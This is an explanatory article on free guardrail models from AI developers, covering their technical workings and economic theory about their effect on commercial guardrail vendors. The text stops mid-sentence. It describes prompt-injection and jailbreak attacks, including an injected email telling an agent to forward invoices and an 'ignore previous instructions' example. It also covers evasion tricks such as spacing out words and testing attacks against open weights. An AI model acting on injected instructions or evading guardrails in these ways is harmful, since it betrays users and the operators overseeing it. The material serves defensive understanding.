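# Free guardrail models from AI developers and their effect on the guardrail market

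## What free guardrail models are and how they work

A guardrail is software that checks an AI system's inputs or outputs and blocks, flags or changes whatever breaks a policy. Businesses add guardrails to applications that run on a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to write one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. These applications include chatbots and, more recently, agents, which can also take actions such as sending email or running code. Many guardrails are themselves trained models. A guardrail model is a classifier that takes in text or an image and returns a label or a score.

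Since 2023 several companies that develop large language models have given guardrail models away. Meta released Llama Guard in December 2023, and Google, IBM, NVIDIA, Alibaba, OpenAI and Mistral AI have since released their own. All of them publish open weights, so anyone can download the model's parameters (the numbers set by training) and run it on their own machines, though the licence may impose conditions. Other firms sell software that does the same job, so it is puzzling that the developers give theirs away. People also disagree about how the free models affect those firms and robustness research, which tries to make AI systems and their guardrails withstand deliberate attacks. Much of this depends on technical details, because the free models differ in what they catch, what they cost to run and how much of a finished product they can replace.

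### The path of one message

A customer might ask a phone retailer's support assistant, "How can I figure out the pin code to a phone?" *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy et al., 2025), a paper on IBM's guardrail model, uses this question as an example of what a guardrail has to judge. It is a good example because the customer may have forgotten the code or stolen the phone.

For the input check, the retailer's application first sends the question to a guardrail model, along with a description of what the retailer forbids. The guardrail model returns a verdict, and ordinary code in the application acts on it by stopping the message, logging it for a human, removing part of it, or carrying on. If it carries on, the application passes the question to the main model with the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and any documents it has looked up. The main model drafts a reply,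 which the application sends to a guardrail model for an output check before the customer sees it. The draft might tell the customer to bring proof of purchase to a shop, or it might explain how to get past the lock. The input check cannot distinguish these cases because it runs before the draft is written.

Meta's *Announcing Purple Llama* (2023), the post that launched Llama Guard, recommended checking every input and output against guidelines that suit the application. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the documentation for its Llama models, tells developers to check a user's message without the assistant's reply, but to include the user's message when they check the reply, because the message supplies context.

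Checking both the user's message and the chatbot's reply adds two model calls and extra delay to every turn of the conversation. The reply is harder to check because most chatbots show their text as the main model writes it, whereas most guardrail models need the complete reply. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) by Alibaba's Qwen Team describes one way around this. A variant called Stream Qwen3Guard has an extra layer that classifies the reply at each new token, so the application can stop a reply partway through.

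A guardrail's recall is the share of harmful items it catches, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless items it wrongly flags. Neither number means much alone, because a guardrail that flags everything has perfect recall but also a 100% false positive rate.

### Harmful content, jailbreaks and prompt injection

Harmful content is identified by its subject, such as bomb instructions, threats or a stranger's medical records, whereas a jailbreak is identified by its method. A jailbreak is an input meant to make a model produce what its developer or deployer forbids, for instance by telling the model to play a character who has no rules. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that a model reads to make it act against its user or operator. Meta's *Model Card* for its first injection detector attributes this weakness to the way applications combine untrusted text from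 outsiders with everything else the model processes.

Jailbreaks and prompt injections also differ in who the attacker is. In a jailbreak it is the user, while in a prompt injection it is whoever wrote the web page or email, and the user is often the victim. A page that tells a shopping agent to forward its user's home address contains no violence, hatred or sex for a classifier of harmful subjects to detect. Conversely, a plain request for bomb instructions is harmful but doesn't try to trick the model.

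Free tools differ in which of these problems they cover. Llama Guard 4, the current version, sorts text into 14 categories of harm, which do not include jailbreaks or prompt injection. Meta has a separate model, Prompt Guard, for those. Google's ShieldGemma covers only harmful content. Qwen3Guard has eight categories of harm plus a jailbreak label that applies only to inputs, on the reasoning that an output should be judged by its content, however the user obtained it. Granite Guardian covers harm and jailbreaks, as well as some faults that involve no attacker, such as an answer that the retrieved documents do not support or a badly formed call to an outside tool.

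The same label can mean different things. In the documentation for Granite Guardian, IBM's example of a jailbreak is a prompt that asks the model to imagine being a bad doctor who makes mean comments, and then to diagnose a headache. Granite Guardian is expected to flag this prompt, but plenty of operators would let it through as a joke.

Free guardrail models cover prompt injection the least. Prompt Guard addresses it directly, but its second version dropped the first version's separate "injection" class and concentrates on explicit attacks, according to *Prompt Guard 2*, a documentation page from the software company Mozilla.ai. An injected sentence that looks like an ordinary request ("please copy the accountant in on this") may well pass.

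### Llama Guard and the models like it

Llama Guard is a language model that moderates messages by generating a written assessment. The developer fills in a template that begins with an instruction to check for unsafe content in either the user's or the assistant's messages. The template then lists the harm categories to detect, called the taxonomy, followed by the conversation. It ends with an instruction to assess only the last message and answer in a fixed format. The first line must be "safe" or "unsafe". If it is "unsafe", a second line must list the codes of the violated categories, such as "S1,S2".

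The standard taxonomy has 14 categories, numbered S1 to S14: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex crimes, child exploitation, defamation, specialized advice, privacy, intellectual property, indiscriminate weapons, hate, self-harm, sexual content, elections and code interpreter abuse. S6 covers any specialized financial, medical or legal advice, so the standard list would not work for a health service. Because the taxonomy is plain text in the prompt, the health service can delete S6 or rewrite its description, which Meta allows for. But the model was trained on one particular list, so the developer has to test how well it handles a different one.

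Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters and runs on a single GPU, the kind of processor most AI models need. It checks text, or text together with images. Meta did not design it to check images alone, and it does not support AI-generated images.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so someone who holds a guardrail model's weights can use the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" as a measure of confidence. Padhi and colleagues describe this as the general practice for guardrails built on language models. For Granite Guardian, they first pool the scores of different variants of each answer, which they consider more robust.

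Granite Guardian checks for one risk at a time. Its prompt template contains the model's role, the message or messages to check, a definition of the risk, and an instruction to answer yes or no. IBM also trained the model on an umbrella definition of harm, so an operator who only wants a general verdict does not have to check for bias, violence, profanity and other risks separately. ShieldGemma 2 works similarly for images. According to Google, it returns the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as answers to whether an image violates a given policy.

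Qwen3Guard sorts text into safe, controversial and unsafe, rather than just safe and unsafe. "Controversial" covers content whose harmfulness depends on the setting. The operator chooses a strict mode, which treats controversial items as unsafe, or a loose mode, which lets them through. Human labellers rarely used the middle category, so the Qwen Team had few examples of it and used models to label more. It split its training data in half and trained models on one half with different mixes of safe and unsafe examples, which made some more permissive than others. It then had these models label the other half. When the more permissive models disagreed with the less permissive ones, the item was labelled controversial. The category therefore partly reflects disagreement between classifiers, which may or may not match disagreement between people.

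### Prompt Guard

Prompt Guard is a much smaller model. It takes a string of text and returns only the probability that the string is an attempt to override a language model's instructions. In Meta's example for developers, "Hello, world!" scores 0.001, and a sentence that starts by telling the model to ignore its previous instructions scores 1.000.

The current version comes in two sizes, with 86 million and 22 million parameters. The Prompt Guard 2 entry in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* recommends the smaller one to developers with limited computing power who only need to handle English, though it stops slightly fewer attacks. Both build on DeBERTa, a family of text models that Microsoft publishes under the permissive MIT licence. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* model card explains that Meta also changed the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, because attackers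 had learned to evade classifiers by inserting spaces or breaking up words.

Prompt Guard processes up to 512 tokens at once, and Meta advises splitting longer texts and scanning the pieces in parallel. A web page of 5,000 tokens needs ten scans. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of innocent segments, and the errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one of ten innocent segments is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. A false positive rate that seems negligible for chat messages can therefore cause frequent false alarms for an agent that reads many long documents.

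The main weakness of these models is adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts the wording until it gets through. Meta's card for *Prompt Guard 86M*, the first version, warns that the model is not immune to them. Open weights make such attacks easier because an attacker can test attempts privately on an exact copy of the model.

### Classifiers that read a policy

A policy-reading classifier takes the policy as text each time it runs, so a new policy doesn't require retraining. Llama Guard's editable categories were a step in this direction, and newer models are built mainly to work this way.

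To use gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released in October 2025, a developer supplies a written policy and the content to judge. The model reasons in text about how the policy applies, then gives a label. The developer can set the reasoning level to low, medium or high, and can read the reasoning afterwards. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the model as interpreting the policy at inference time, meaning when it runs rather than when it is trained. A games forum that decides to allow talk of in-game killing can therefore edit its policy without retraining the model. In *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), OpenAI added ready-made policies for services with teenage users, formatted as prompts for the model.

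This reasoning takes computing time. OpenAI concedes in its *Technical Report* (2025) on the model that it is hard to run across all the content on a platform. For the model's internal counterpart, Safety Reasoner, OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to select content for it to check, and sometimes lets the reasoning finish after the user has seen the reply. The company also reports that a dedicated classifier can still do better if it has trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples. The visible reasoning is also weaker evidence than it looks. OpenAI warns that it can contain invented material, including wording that does not match the policy the model was supposed to apply.

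Mistral AI's Shieldstral, from August 2026, gets its flexibility without the reasoning. Its input has three parts: an instruction that sets the context and the strictness, a query in the form of one yes-or-no question ("Does this content promote violence?"), and the document to judge. Shieldstral processes all of it once and produces a raw score for the answer "yes" and another for "no". The paper *Shieldstral* (2026) gives the formula that turns them into a single number between 0 and 1:

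$$s = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

Suppose the score for "yes" is 2.0 and the score for "no" is 0.5. Then e to the power 2.0 is about 7.39, and e to the power 0.5 is about 1.65. Dividing 7.39 by their sum, 9.04, gives 0.82. This is above the standard threshold of 0.5, so the answer counts as yes and the application treats the content as a violation. Only the gap between the scores matters, so 5.0 and 3.5 would also give 0.82. An operator who finds that the guardrail flags too much content can raise the threshold to 0.9. This item would then pass, because its gap is 1.5 and reaching 0.9 requires a gap of about 2.2. Raising the threshold lowers both the false positive rate and recall.

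For this to work, the model's answer has to depend on the question as well as on whether the text is harmful. To train for this, Mistral AI's researchers had a language model rewrite a harmless text so that it violated one category but not a neighbouring one, then paired the rewritten text with a question about each category. One training example, a message that encourages someone to set a house on fire while its occupants sleep, is labelled "yes" for a question about physical violence and "no" for a question about the neighbouring category. The full training set held about 54.1 million samples, of which 45.2 million came from open-source text datasets.

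With this design, the model gives one answer per question, so an operator who wants separate verdicts on violence, fraud and self-harm must either run it three times or settle for a single verdict from one broader question.

NVIDIA and IBM now combine the approaches. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) can apply a standard taxonomy or a policy that the developer writes, with reasoning switched on or off. In NVIDIA's example, a question about supplements to reduce cholesterol is unsafe under the default policy but safe under a custom policy that permits general health advice. IBM's Granite Guardian also accepts custom criteria and has a thinking mode.

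### Toolkits

A guardrail toolkit is code that runs several checks around an AI system. NVIDIA released one, NeMo Guardrails, in April 2023, before any of the free guardrail models described here. The application's developer configures which checks to run on the user's message, the course of the dialogue, documents the application retrieves, calls to outside tools, and the reply. Each check can be a simple rule, a guardrail model, or a call to a commercial service, so both paid and free guardrails can reach customers through the toolkit.

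Meta's LlamaFirewall is aimed more at agents. At its release, SecurityWeek, a trade publication, described it as a tool for coordinating guard models that can detect prompt injections, insecure code and risky interactions with plug-ins. Besides Prompt Guard 2, it includes an auditor that compares an agent's reasoning with the user's request, and a scanner for unsafe code.

An email agent asked to summarise an inbox might find a stranger's message telling it to forward the latest invoices to an outside address. Prompt Guard scans the message first because it takes little compute. If the instruction is worded blandly enough to get past it, the main model may plan to forward the invoices. The auditor may still catch this, since forwarding invoices has nothing to do with summarising an inbox. A content classifier such as Llama Guard, running on the final summary, would probably not flag anything.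 Chaining different kinds of checks can therefore catch attacks that one check would miss, though each check adds delay and its own false alarms.

### The main releases

The table gives the latest version of each line, along with the first Llama Guard for comparison. B stands for billions of parameters and M for millions.

| Release | Developer | Date | Size | Licence | Job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
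| NeMo Guardrails | NVIDIA | April 2023 | code only | Apache 2.0 | toolkit that chains checks |
| Llama Guard | Meta | December 2023 | 7B | Llama 2 community licence | harmful text |
| ShieldGemma | Google | July 2024 | 2B, 9B, 27B | Gemma terms | harmful text |
| ShieldGemma 2 | Google | March 2025 | 4B | Gemma terms | harmful images |
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta | April 2025 | 12B | Llama 4 community licence | harmful text, with or without images |
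| Prompt Guard 2 | Meta | April 2025 | 22M, 86M | Llama community licence | jailbreaks, prompt injection |
| LlamaFirewall | Meta | April 2025 | code and models | open source | toolkit for agents |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron Safety Guard v3 | NVIDIA | August 2025 | 8B | NVIDIA and Llama 3.1 licences | harmful text |
| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | September 2025 | 0.6B, 4B, 8B | Apache 2.0 | harmful text, jailbreaks, streaming |
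| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | October 2025 | 20B, 120B | Apache 2.0 plus usage policy | text, written policy |
| Granite Guardian 4.1 | IBM | April 2026 | 8B | Apache 2.0 | harm, jailbreaks, unsupported answers, custom criteria |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | NVIDIA | June 2026 | 4B | OpenMDW-1.1 plus Gemma terms | text and images, written policy |
| Shieldstral | Mistral AI | August 2026 | 3.8B | Apache 2.0 | text and images, written policy |

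Some of the dates come from companies that distribute the models: 29 April 2025 for Llama Guard 4 (NVIDIA, 2025), 23 September 2025 for Qwen3Guard (Featherless AI, *Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B*, 2025), and April 2026 for Granite Guardian 4.1 (the model library Ollama). Mistral AI calls Shieldstral a 3B model, but its *Shieldstral 1.0* (2026) documentation lists 3.8 billion parameters.

Every guardrail model in the table from October 2025 onwards accepts a policy or criteria in the operator's own words. Adapting a classifier to one customer's rules used to be skilled work that a vendor could charge for, and part of that work is now writing a paragraph. No successor to ShieldGemma 2 or Llama Guard 4, the latest models in the two oldest lines, seems to have appeared by December 2026.

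### What "free" covers

None of these models carries a licence fee, but users still pay for computing. Llama Guard 4 and Shieldstral both need a GPU. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* says 16 gigabytes of GPU memory is enough for Shieldstral, and TechInformed reported the same for the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model. Users without a GPU can pay for a hosted model instead, and DeepInfra's *Llama-Guard-4-12B* page offers Llama Guard 4 at $0.18 per million tokens. If each check takes in 1,000 tokens and each turn needs two checks, a million turns use two billion tokens and cost $360, which is small next to an engineer's salary. Delay can matter more than money. IBM recommends its main Granite Guardian models for jobs such as monitoring and spot checks, where moderate cost and speed are acceptable. For jobs with tighter limits, it suggests much smaller models, such as one with 38 million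 parameters that recognises hate, abuse and profanity.

Tuning is the larger expense, and the developers tend to say explicitly that it is the user's responsibility. IBM says that custom risk definitions require testing, and that it trained and tested Granite Guardian only on English. Meta optimised Llama Guard 4 for English text and expects developers to do their own testing in other languages. A bank in Jakarta, for example, would still have testing and tuning to do after downloading either model.

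Free guardrail models also need upkeep. Operators have to watch for changes in how attackers word their prompts, and a careful operator would retest before switching to a new version. IBM calls Granite Guardian 4.1 a direct replacement for version 3.3, but it scored slightly lower than 3.3 on one general safety measure while improving elsewhere. Work on a free project can also stop, as it did when the owner of the toolkit LLM Guard archived it.

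Free guardrail models come with different licence terms. Apache 2.0, which covers Qwen3Guard, Granite Guardian and Shieldstral, lets anyone use, change and sell the software if they keep the notices. OpenAI uses the same licence but adds a usage policy. Meta's community licences forbid certain uses, require products to display the words "Built with Llama", and require the very largest companies to get separate permission. According to Meta's *Llama Guard 3 11B Vision* page, the Llama 3.2 licence also grants no rights in its multimodal models (those that handle images as well as text) to people or companies based in the European Union, although they may be end users of a product that contains one. Llama Guard 4 is also multimodal, and NVIDIA's catalogue lists it under the Llama 4 licence, so a European firm has reason to check for a similar clause before building on it.

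A model can also inherit licence conditions from the model it was built on. NVIDIA built Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety on Google's Gemma 3, so its users must accept Google's terms and list of prohibited uses as well as NVIDIA's licence. NVIDIA's 8B text model, which started from Llama 3.1, carries Meta's licence, according to NVIDIA's *llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* (2025) page. Johnnyagah, a small developer who adapted Prompt Guard 2, passes on the Llama licence in *Prompt Injection Guardrail* and advises users to review Meta's terms before commercial use. A start-up that wants to sell a guardrail can therefore build more freely on an Apache-licensed model than on a Llama-based one, which would bind it to the conditions of a large competitor.

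### What commercial vendors sell

Paid guardrails come from specialists such as Lakera, from security companies, and from cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft, which offer them alongside the models they host. The customer usually gets a hosted service. The application sends each message to the vendor, or routes all its traffic through the vendor's gateway, and receives a verdict. The classifier behind that verdict may be no better than a free one, but the vendor also supplies tools that a large organisation would otherwise have to build. These commonly include detectors for personal data and company secrets, a console where staff can set different policies for different applications, and logs that an auditor will accept. Many vendors also update their detectors as they see new attacks across their customers, and some sell red-teaming, in which people or programs attack the customer's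 system to find weaknesses before real attackers do. Customers also get a contract, which free models and toolkits don't come with, that promises a level of service and someone to call at any hour if the guardrail blocks the wrong thing. A free guardrail model competes directly with the vendor's classifier, while a toolkit competes with some of the software around it.

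## What economic theory predicts about free guardrails

Economists call two products complements if a price cut on one makes people want more of the other, and substitutes if it makes them want less. A free guardrail is a complement to the language model it protects and a substitute for the guardrails that vendors sell. Developers may therefore give guardrails away to increase sales of their models. Free guardrails can also reduce sales of paid ones, which affects how much vendors can afford to invest.

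### Complements and the price of a model

The best-known version of the complement argument in the software industry is Joel Spolsky's essay *Strategy Letter V* (2002), published on his site Joel on Software. Spolsky argues that large public companies pay programmers to write software they give away because a company gains when the things its customers buy alongside its product get cheaper. A company should therefore try to turn those things into commodities, meaning interchangeable goods whose sellers compete the price down towards cost. Microsoft, for example, made sure not to sell IBM an exclusive licence to the operating system for the IBM PC, so it could license the same system to the hundreds of firms that cloned IBM's machine. Competition among those firms made PCs cheaper, which increased demand for Microsoft's operating system.

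In *Laws of Tech*, a later essay, the writer Gwern applies this to products made of many layers. A smartphone needs a radio, an operating system and apps, and none of them is worth much without the others, so the technology doesn't determine how their makers will split the revenue. A company that dominates one layer and encourages fierce competition in the rest can end up with most of the revenue. Releasing some free code may be enough, and the company doesn't have to buy or build the other layers.

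A small example shows how much a free guardrail could be worth. Suppose each customer who deploys an AI application buys one model and one guardrail, and the number of customers is 100 minus the combined price of the two. The model costs its seller nothing to supply. If the guardrail costs 20, a seller that charges $p$ for the model gets $80 - p$ customers and earns $p(80 - p)$. The most profitable price is 40, which brings in 40 customers and earns 1,600.

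Now a free guardrail appears that costs customers only 2, for computing. The seller earns $p(98 - p)$, so it raises its price to 49, gets 49 customers and earns 2,401. The free guardrail is worth up to 801 to this seller, and it would be rational to spend anything less than that on building one. For any guardrail price $g$, the seller's best profit is

$$\frac{(100 - g)^2}{4}$$

Customers also benefit, since the model and guardrail together now cost them 51 instead of 60. Much of the combined gain comes from the guardrail vendor's lost profit. If its product also cost 2 to run, the vendor was making 18 on each of 40 customers, or 720 in all, and it loses all of that. This can happen even if the seller doesn't intend to harm the vendor.

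The figure of 801 depends on the customer's full cost of using the free guardrail. Spolsky stresses that economists care about the total price, including the time it takes to set a product up and retrain people. If tuning and testing bring the customer's cost to 12, the model seller charges 44 and earns 1,936, so the free guardrail is worth only 336 to the seller. The paid guardrail's original price matters even more. If it had been 3 instead of 20, replacing it with a guardrail that costs 2 would have been worth about 49. A model seller therefore has little reason to offer a free guardrail when its customers spend only a small part of their budgets on paid ones.

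Lerner and Tirole (2002) argue that a company should release its code only if the extra profit on a complementary product exceeds what it could have earned by selling the code. They expect companies that are too small to compete in the market for the released product, or are falling behind in it, to be the most tempted to release code. Casadesus-Masanell and Llanes formally modeled firms that choose which parts of their software to open, and likewise found that firms with lower-quality products are generally more willing to open some of their technology.

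In the example, the seller gives up no profit by making its guardrail free. If it charged 10 for the guardrail, it would have to cut the model's price to 41 to keep its 49 customers, and its profit after the guardrail's running costs would still be 2,401. But a developer that doesn't charge loses revenue from people who would buy its guardrail to use with another company's model, so one with a good guardrail and a small share of the model market gives up the most.

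### Where the complement theory fits badly

The example works only if the seller can raise the price of its model, which a developer that charges nothing for its model can't do. A cheap guardrail increases that developer's users from 80 to 98, but it earns nothing from any of them. Lerner and Tirole argue in a footnote that the owner of a software platform with a permissive open licence has no incentive to force down the price of complements, because it cannot charge more for the platform afterwards.

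A developer that gives away a guardrail may earn money elsewhere, in which case the strength of the theory depends on how closely the guardrail is connected to what the developer sells. The connection is direct for a chip-maker, because each new AI application and its guardrail need processors. For a company that earns its money from advertising, a free guardrail has to lead to more AI applications, which then somehow have to lead to more or better advertising. Gwern lists both kinds of company as examples, but the theory is much more convincing for the chip-maker.

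Competition among model sellers also weakens the case for giving away a guardrail. If customers regard several models as interchangeable, the models' price is already close to cost, and customers keep the whole saving from a cheaper guardrail. Even if five sellers kept the price at the monopoly level and shared the gain equally, the one that paid for the guardrail would collect about 160 of the 801. For this reason, Lerner and Tirole predict that corporate subsidies to open-source projects will stay limited unless the beneficiaries form a consortium. A developer can reduce the problem by making its guardrail work best with its own models.

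*The Private Value of Open Source Innovation* finds that companies that release open source code are larger and face less competition on average. That fits the theory, but stable differences between firms account for most of the pattern. The study also estimates what a release is worth to a company from its share price over the following three days. This method is unlikely to help with guardrails, because one small classifier would hardly move the shares of Google or Meta.

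A zero price does not make a product a commodity. Spolsky points out that users still face switching costs when they move from Microsoft Office to a free rival, and that he stuck with an inferior browser because he was used to one keyboard shortcut. A company that has spent months adjusting a guardrail's thresholds, writing exceptions and training reviewers would have to redo some of that work with a different taxonomy, so a vendor's existing customers may stay while new customers try the free model first.

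Almost any giveaway can be explained after the fact as a way to increase demand for a complementary product. Spolsky says that Netscape opened its browser's code to keep browsers cheap, but concedes that its managers probably didn't know what they were doing and that the programmers' plan happened to suit the strategy. Another of his examples, Sun, fits the theory poorly because it sold hardware but promoted Java, a programming system that lets the same software run on anyone's hardware. Gwern's cautionary example is Stability AI, which paid for the development of image-generation models, gave them away, and found little demand for its own hosted service, while competitors and hobbyists benefited. A company that gives away a guardrail may likewise have a bad plan or no plan.

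### What a free product does to a vendor's investment

*Innovation, Rent Extraction, and Integration in Systems Markets* (Farrell and Katz, 2000) models how a dominant firm's interest in cheap complements affects the firms that make them. Customers need two components, one sold by a monopolist and the other by several competing firms. The competitor with the best version can charge its cost plus the value of its lead over the runner-up, because at any higher price customers would do better with the runner-up. The monopolist then prices its own component to capture what is left of the customers' gain.

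The monopolist therefore profits from improving the second-best version, even if nobody buys it. Farrell and Katz call this an investment squeeze. The equivalent for guardrails would be a free model that serious customers never deploy but mention whenever they negotiate with a vendor. The developer would benefit even if the vendor kept the sale at a lower price, because the customer would have more left to spend on the developer's language model.

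Farrell and Katz illustrate the effect on research with two suppliers, each of which pays for a chance at a breakthrough. For one setting of their cost formula, two independent suppliers each choose a one-in-three chance of success. If the monopolist owns one of them, that supplier's chance rises to one in two and the independent's falls to one in four. Combined research spending rises from 0.22 to 0.31 of a breakthrough's value, even though the independent supplier spends less. Evidence that guardrail vendors have cut their research therefore wouldn't establish that total research has fallen.

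A second example follows one vendor's decision. The vendor earns 2 for each point by which its quality exceeds that of the free product. Its quality is 80, it has fixed costs of 40, and it can reach a quality of 95 by spending another 25. If the free product has quality $f$ and the vendor's fixed costs are $F$, its profit is

$$2(80 - f) - F \quad \text{without the upgrade}$$

$$2(95 - f) - F - 25 \quad \text{with it}$$

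Subtracting one from the other leaves 30 − 25 = 5. The free product's quality cancels out, so the upgrade adds 5 as long as that quality is below 80. But the vendor also has to cover its fixed costs, and whether it can depends on the free product.

| Free quality | Fixed costs | Profit without upgrade | Profit with upgrade | Vendor's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 20 | 25 | upgrades and survives |
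| 70 | 40 | −20 | −15 | exits |
| 70 | 10 | 10 | 15 | upgrades and survives |

In the second row, the upgrade is still worth making on its own, but the vendor closes. Investment would stay steady until the free product's quality passed 62.5, then stop. In the third row, the vendor builds on free weights instead of training its own model from scratch, which cuts its fixed costs to 10 and lets it survive until the free quality reaches 77.5. Free weights therefore both take customers from the vendor and lower its costs, and theory alone doesn't determine which effect is larger.

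The saving in fixed costs helps vendors less as a group, because their rivals can make the same saving. If another start-up uses the same weights and reaches a quality of 90, the upgraded vendor's lead shrinks to 5 points. The vendor then earns 10, which doesn't cover its costs of 35.

Commoditization can also hurt the company that causes it. Gwern notes that suppliers with almost no profit can't afford to develop technology the dominant firm will later want from them. Apple, for instance, apparently has to lend its hardware suppliers large sums to get new materials and manufacturing techniques. A developer that cuts guardrail vendors' profits far enough may likewise have to pay for future robustness research itself.

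Lerner and Tirole (2004) surveyed formal models of free software in *The Economics of Technology Sharing* and found conflicting conclusions about innovation. In a growth model by Saint-Paul, people who give software away add innovations of their own but reduce the profits that motivate commercial firms, and the damage outweighs the gain unless the commercial sector is quite profitable. Schmidt and Schnitzer expect free projects to produce fixes and modest adaptations but to provide too little incentive for major breakthroughs. In Gaudeul's model, developers and people with little money use the free program, while others pay for one with a better interface. This model resembles the guardrail market more closely because vendors sell much besides the classifier. It implies that vendors could lose the classifier business and still have something to sell, though they might then spend more on interfaces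 than on resistance to attack.

### Competition and innovation

Free guardrails make the market more competitive, and competition can either encourage or discourage research. In *Competition and Innovation*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) studied 311 firms listed in London between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition by how thin profit margins were in each of 17 industries. Innovation rose with competition until near the median level of competition, where profits after the cost of capital were about 5% of sales, and then fell.

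Innovation can also change how competitive an industry is, so the researchers looked separately at changes in competition that came from government policy, such as the Thatcher-era privatisations and the European single market, and found a curve of the same shape. The curve also appeared when they measured innovation by research spending instead of patents, but they had much less data on spending and the result was not statistically significant.

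The explanation starts with a firm's incentive to innovate, which is the difference between what it would earn afterwards and what it earns now. Evenly matched firms may earn good profits without innovating. Competition lowers those profits, so the firms gain more by getting ahead. A firm that has fallen behind already earns little, so competition mainly reduces what it would gain by catching up. As competition grows, evenly matched firms pull ahead of each other sooner, and firms that are behind take longer to catch up. Industries then spend more of their time with one firm ahead and another behind, and the discouraging effect of competition on innovation outweighs the encouraging one.

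Two guardrail vendors could go through the same process. Suppose both have a quality of 80 and earn 20 each because they avoid undercutting one another. If one of them spends 25 to reach 95, it will earn 30 from its 15-point lead. That is only 10 more than it earns already, so it doesn't upgrade. Then a developer releases a free guardrail with a quality of 80, and neither vendor can charge for its current product. Upgrading would now raise a vendor's revenue from nothing to 30, so it is worth spending the 25. But that leaves only 5 to cover the vendor's fixed costs, and if those are higher it will close instead.

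It isn't clear which side of the peak the guardrail market is on. The firms in the study all had to make money in the markets where they competed, whereas a developer can supply a free guardrail at a loss for as long as it likes. In the model that Aghion and colleagues built, a firm that is behind sometimes catches up by copying instead of doing research, and when copying is easier, innovation peaks at a higher level and under more intense competition. Open weights make copying very easy, but this is a weak reason for optimism because the model counts a successful copy as an innovation.

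### Free-riding and crowding out

Vendors invest in guardrails to make a profit, but much robustness research has no particular buyer. Publishing a new attack, a labelled dataset or more robust open weights helps everyone who runs a guardrail, including those who contributed nothing. Economists call such research a public good, and expect people to supply too little of it because each waits for somebody else to pay.

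In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian argues that the severity of free riding depends on how individual efforts combine. He illustrates this with a city wall, whose strength may depend on the builders' total effort or on its lowest point. Or the city may have several walls, of which only the highest matters.

If total effort determines success, whoever has the most to gain relative to their costs supplies all of it. Suppose $x$ units of effort, at a cost of 1 each, make a shared guardrail work with probability $x/(1+x)$. Success is worth 9 to a large company and 7 to a smaller one. The large company's best choice is to supply 2 units. The smaller company would supply about 1.65 units on its own, but supplies none because the large company already supplies 2. The guardrail therefore works 67% of the time. Together the companies value success at 16, which would justify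 3 units and a success rate of 75%. The outcome is the same if only the best effort counts, as it might when one team finds a training method that everybody can then adopt.

When an attacker can choose among targets, security depends on the weakest defence. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon needs only one chatbot that will give them, so extra work on the best-protected chatbots achieves little. Varian finds that the level of security is then set by the party with the least to gain relative to its costs, and nobody has a reason to do more than that party does. A free guardrail lowers costs for such companies, and once they do more, the others have reason to do more too. Free guardrails can therefore displace companies' own efforts when security depends on everyone's combined effort, but encourage them when it depends on the weakest defence.

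Varian also adds an attacker to the model. If defence costs less than attack, relative to what each side has at stake, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to deter an attack. If attack costs relatively less, the defender has to make the maximum effort. Open weights lower the cost of both defence and attack, and which cost falls further will vary with the kind of attack.

Free-riding can also happen within a single application. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) shows that adding backup layers can make a system less reliable, because the people responsible for each layer rely on the others. A team that knows Llama Guard is running may put less work into its own checks.

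Research on public goods also offers a precise account of crowding out, which is a fall in private contributions in response to somebody else's provision. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, analysed it for government spending. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Public Goods*, a set of lecture notes on their model, writes the total supply as

$$g = \sum_i g_i + G$$

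where each $g_i$ is one household's contribution and $G$ is the government's. One of the model's best-known results, as Andreoni and Kanbur (2007), in *Twenty surprising years of BBV*, recall, is that if the government funds the good through a lump-sum tax on the people who already give, it crowds out their gifts completely. Suppose ten firms each give 10 to a research fund. The government taxes each of them 4 and puts the 40 into the fund. Each firm can now cut its gift to 6 and be exactly where it started, with the same money left and the same 100 in the fund, so that is what it does.

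A developer that releases a guardrail isn't taxing anyone, so this result doesn't carry over directly. Suppose a single firm has 20 to spend and wants shared research to receive as much as it keeps for itself. On its own, it contributes 10. If a developer then contributes 6, the combined total is 26 and the firm wants 13 to go to research, so it cuts its own contribution from 10 to 7. Research funding rises by only 3. Crowding out offsets half of the developer's contribution in this example, and the fraction would change with the firm's preferences.

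People also contribute for reasons that the model leaves out. Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, showed that in a model where people care only about the total provided, the share who give falls towards zero as the economy grows. Real charity does not follow this pattern, so Andreoni concluded that a realistic model must include other motives. Lerner and Tirole stress career motives in open-source software, where good work helps a programmer's career because outsiders can see who wrote each piece of code. Similarly, someone who publishes a clever way around a free guardrail gets the credit however much its developer spends, and the free weights give them something to test. Free guardrails could therefore attract more public research than they displace.

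Vendors may react differently from academics. Casadesus-Masanell and Llanes found that firms may become "more closed" when they compete with an outside open-source project. A guardrail vendor could keep its research budget but publish less of the results, so the number of papers would fall even though the amount of research had not.

### Predictions that distinguish the theories

AI use has grown so quickly that the number of guardrail vendors and robustness papers would probably have changed without any free guardrails. Comparing different kinds of guardrail helps with this. The free models cover harmful text much better than prompt injection, so the effects of free competition should appear earlier and more strongly in products that detect harmful text. The theories then differ on several things that people can observe:

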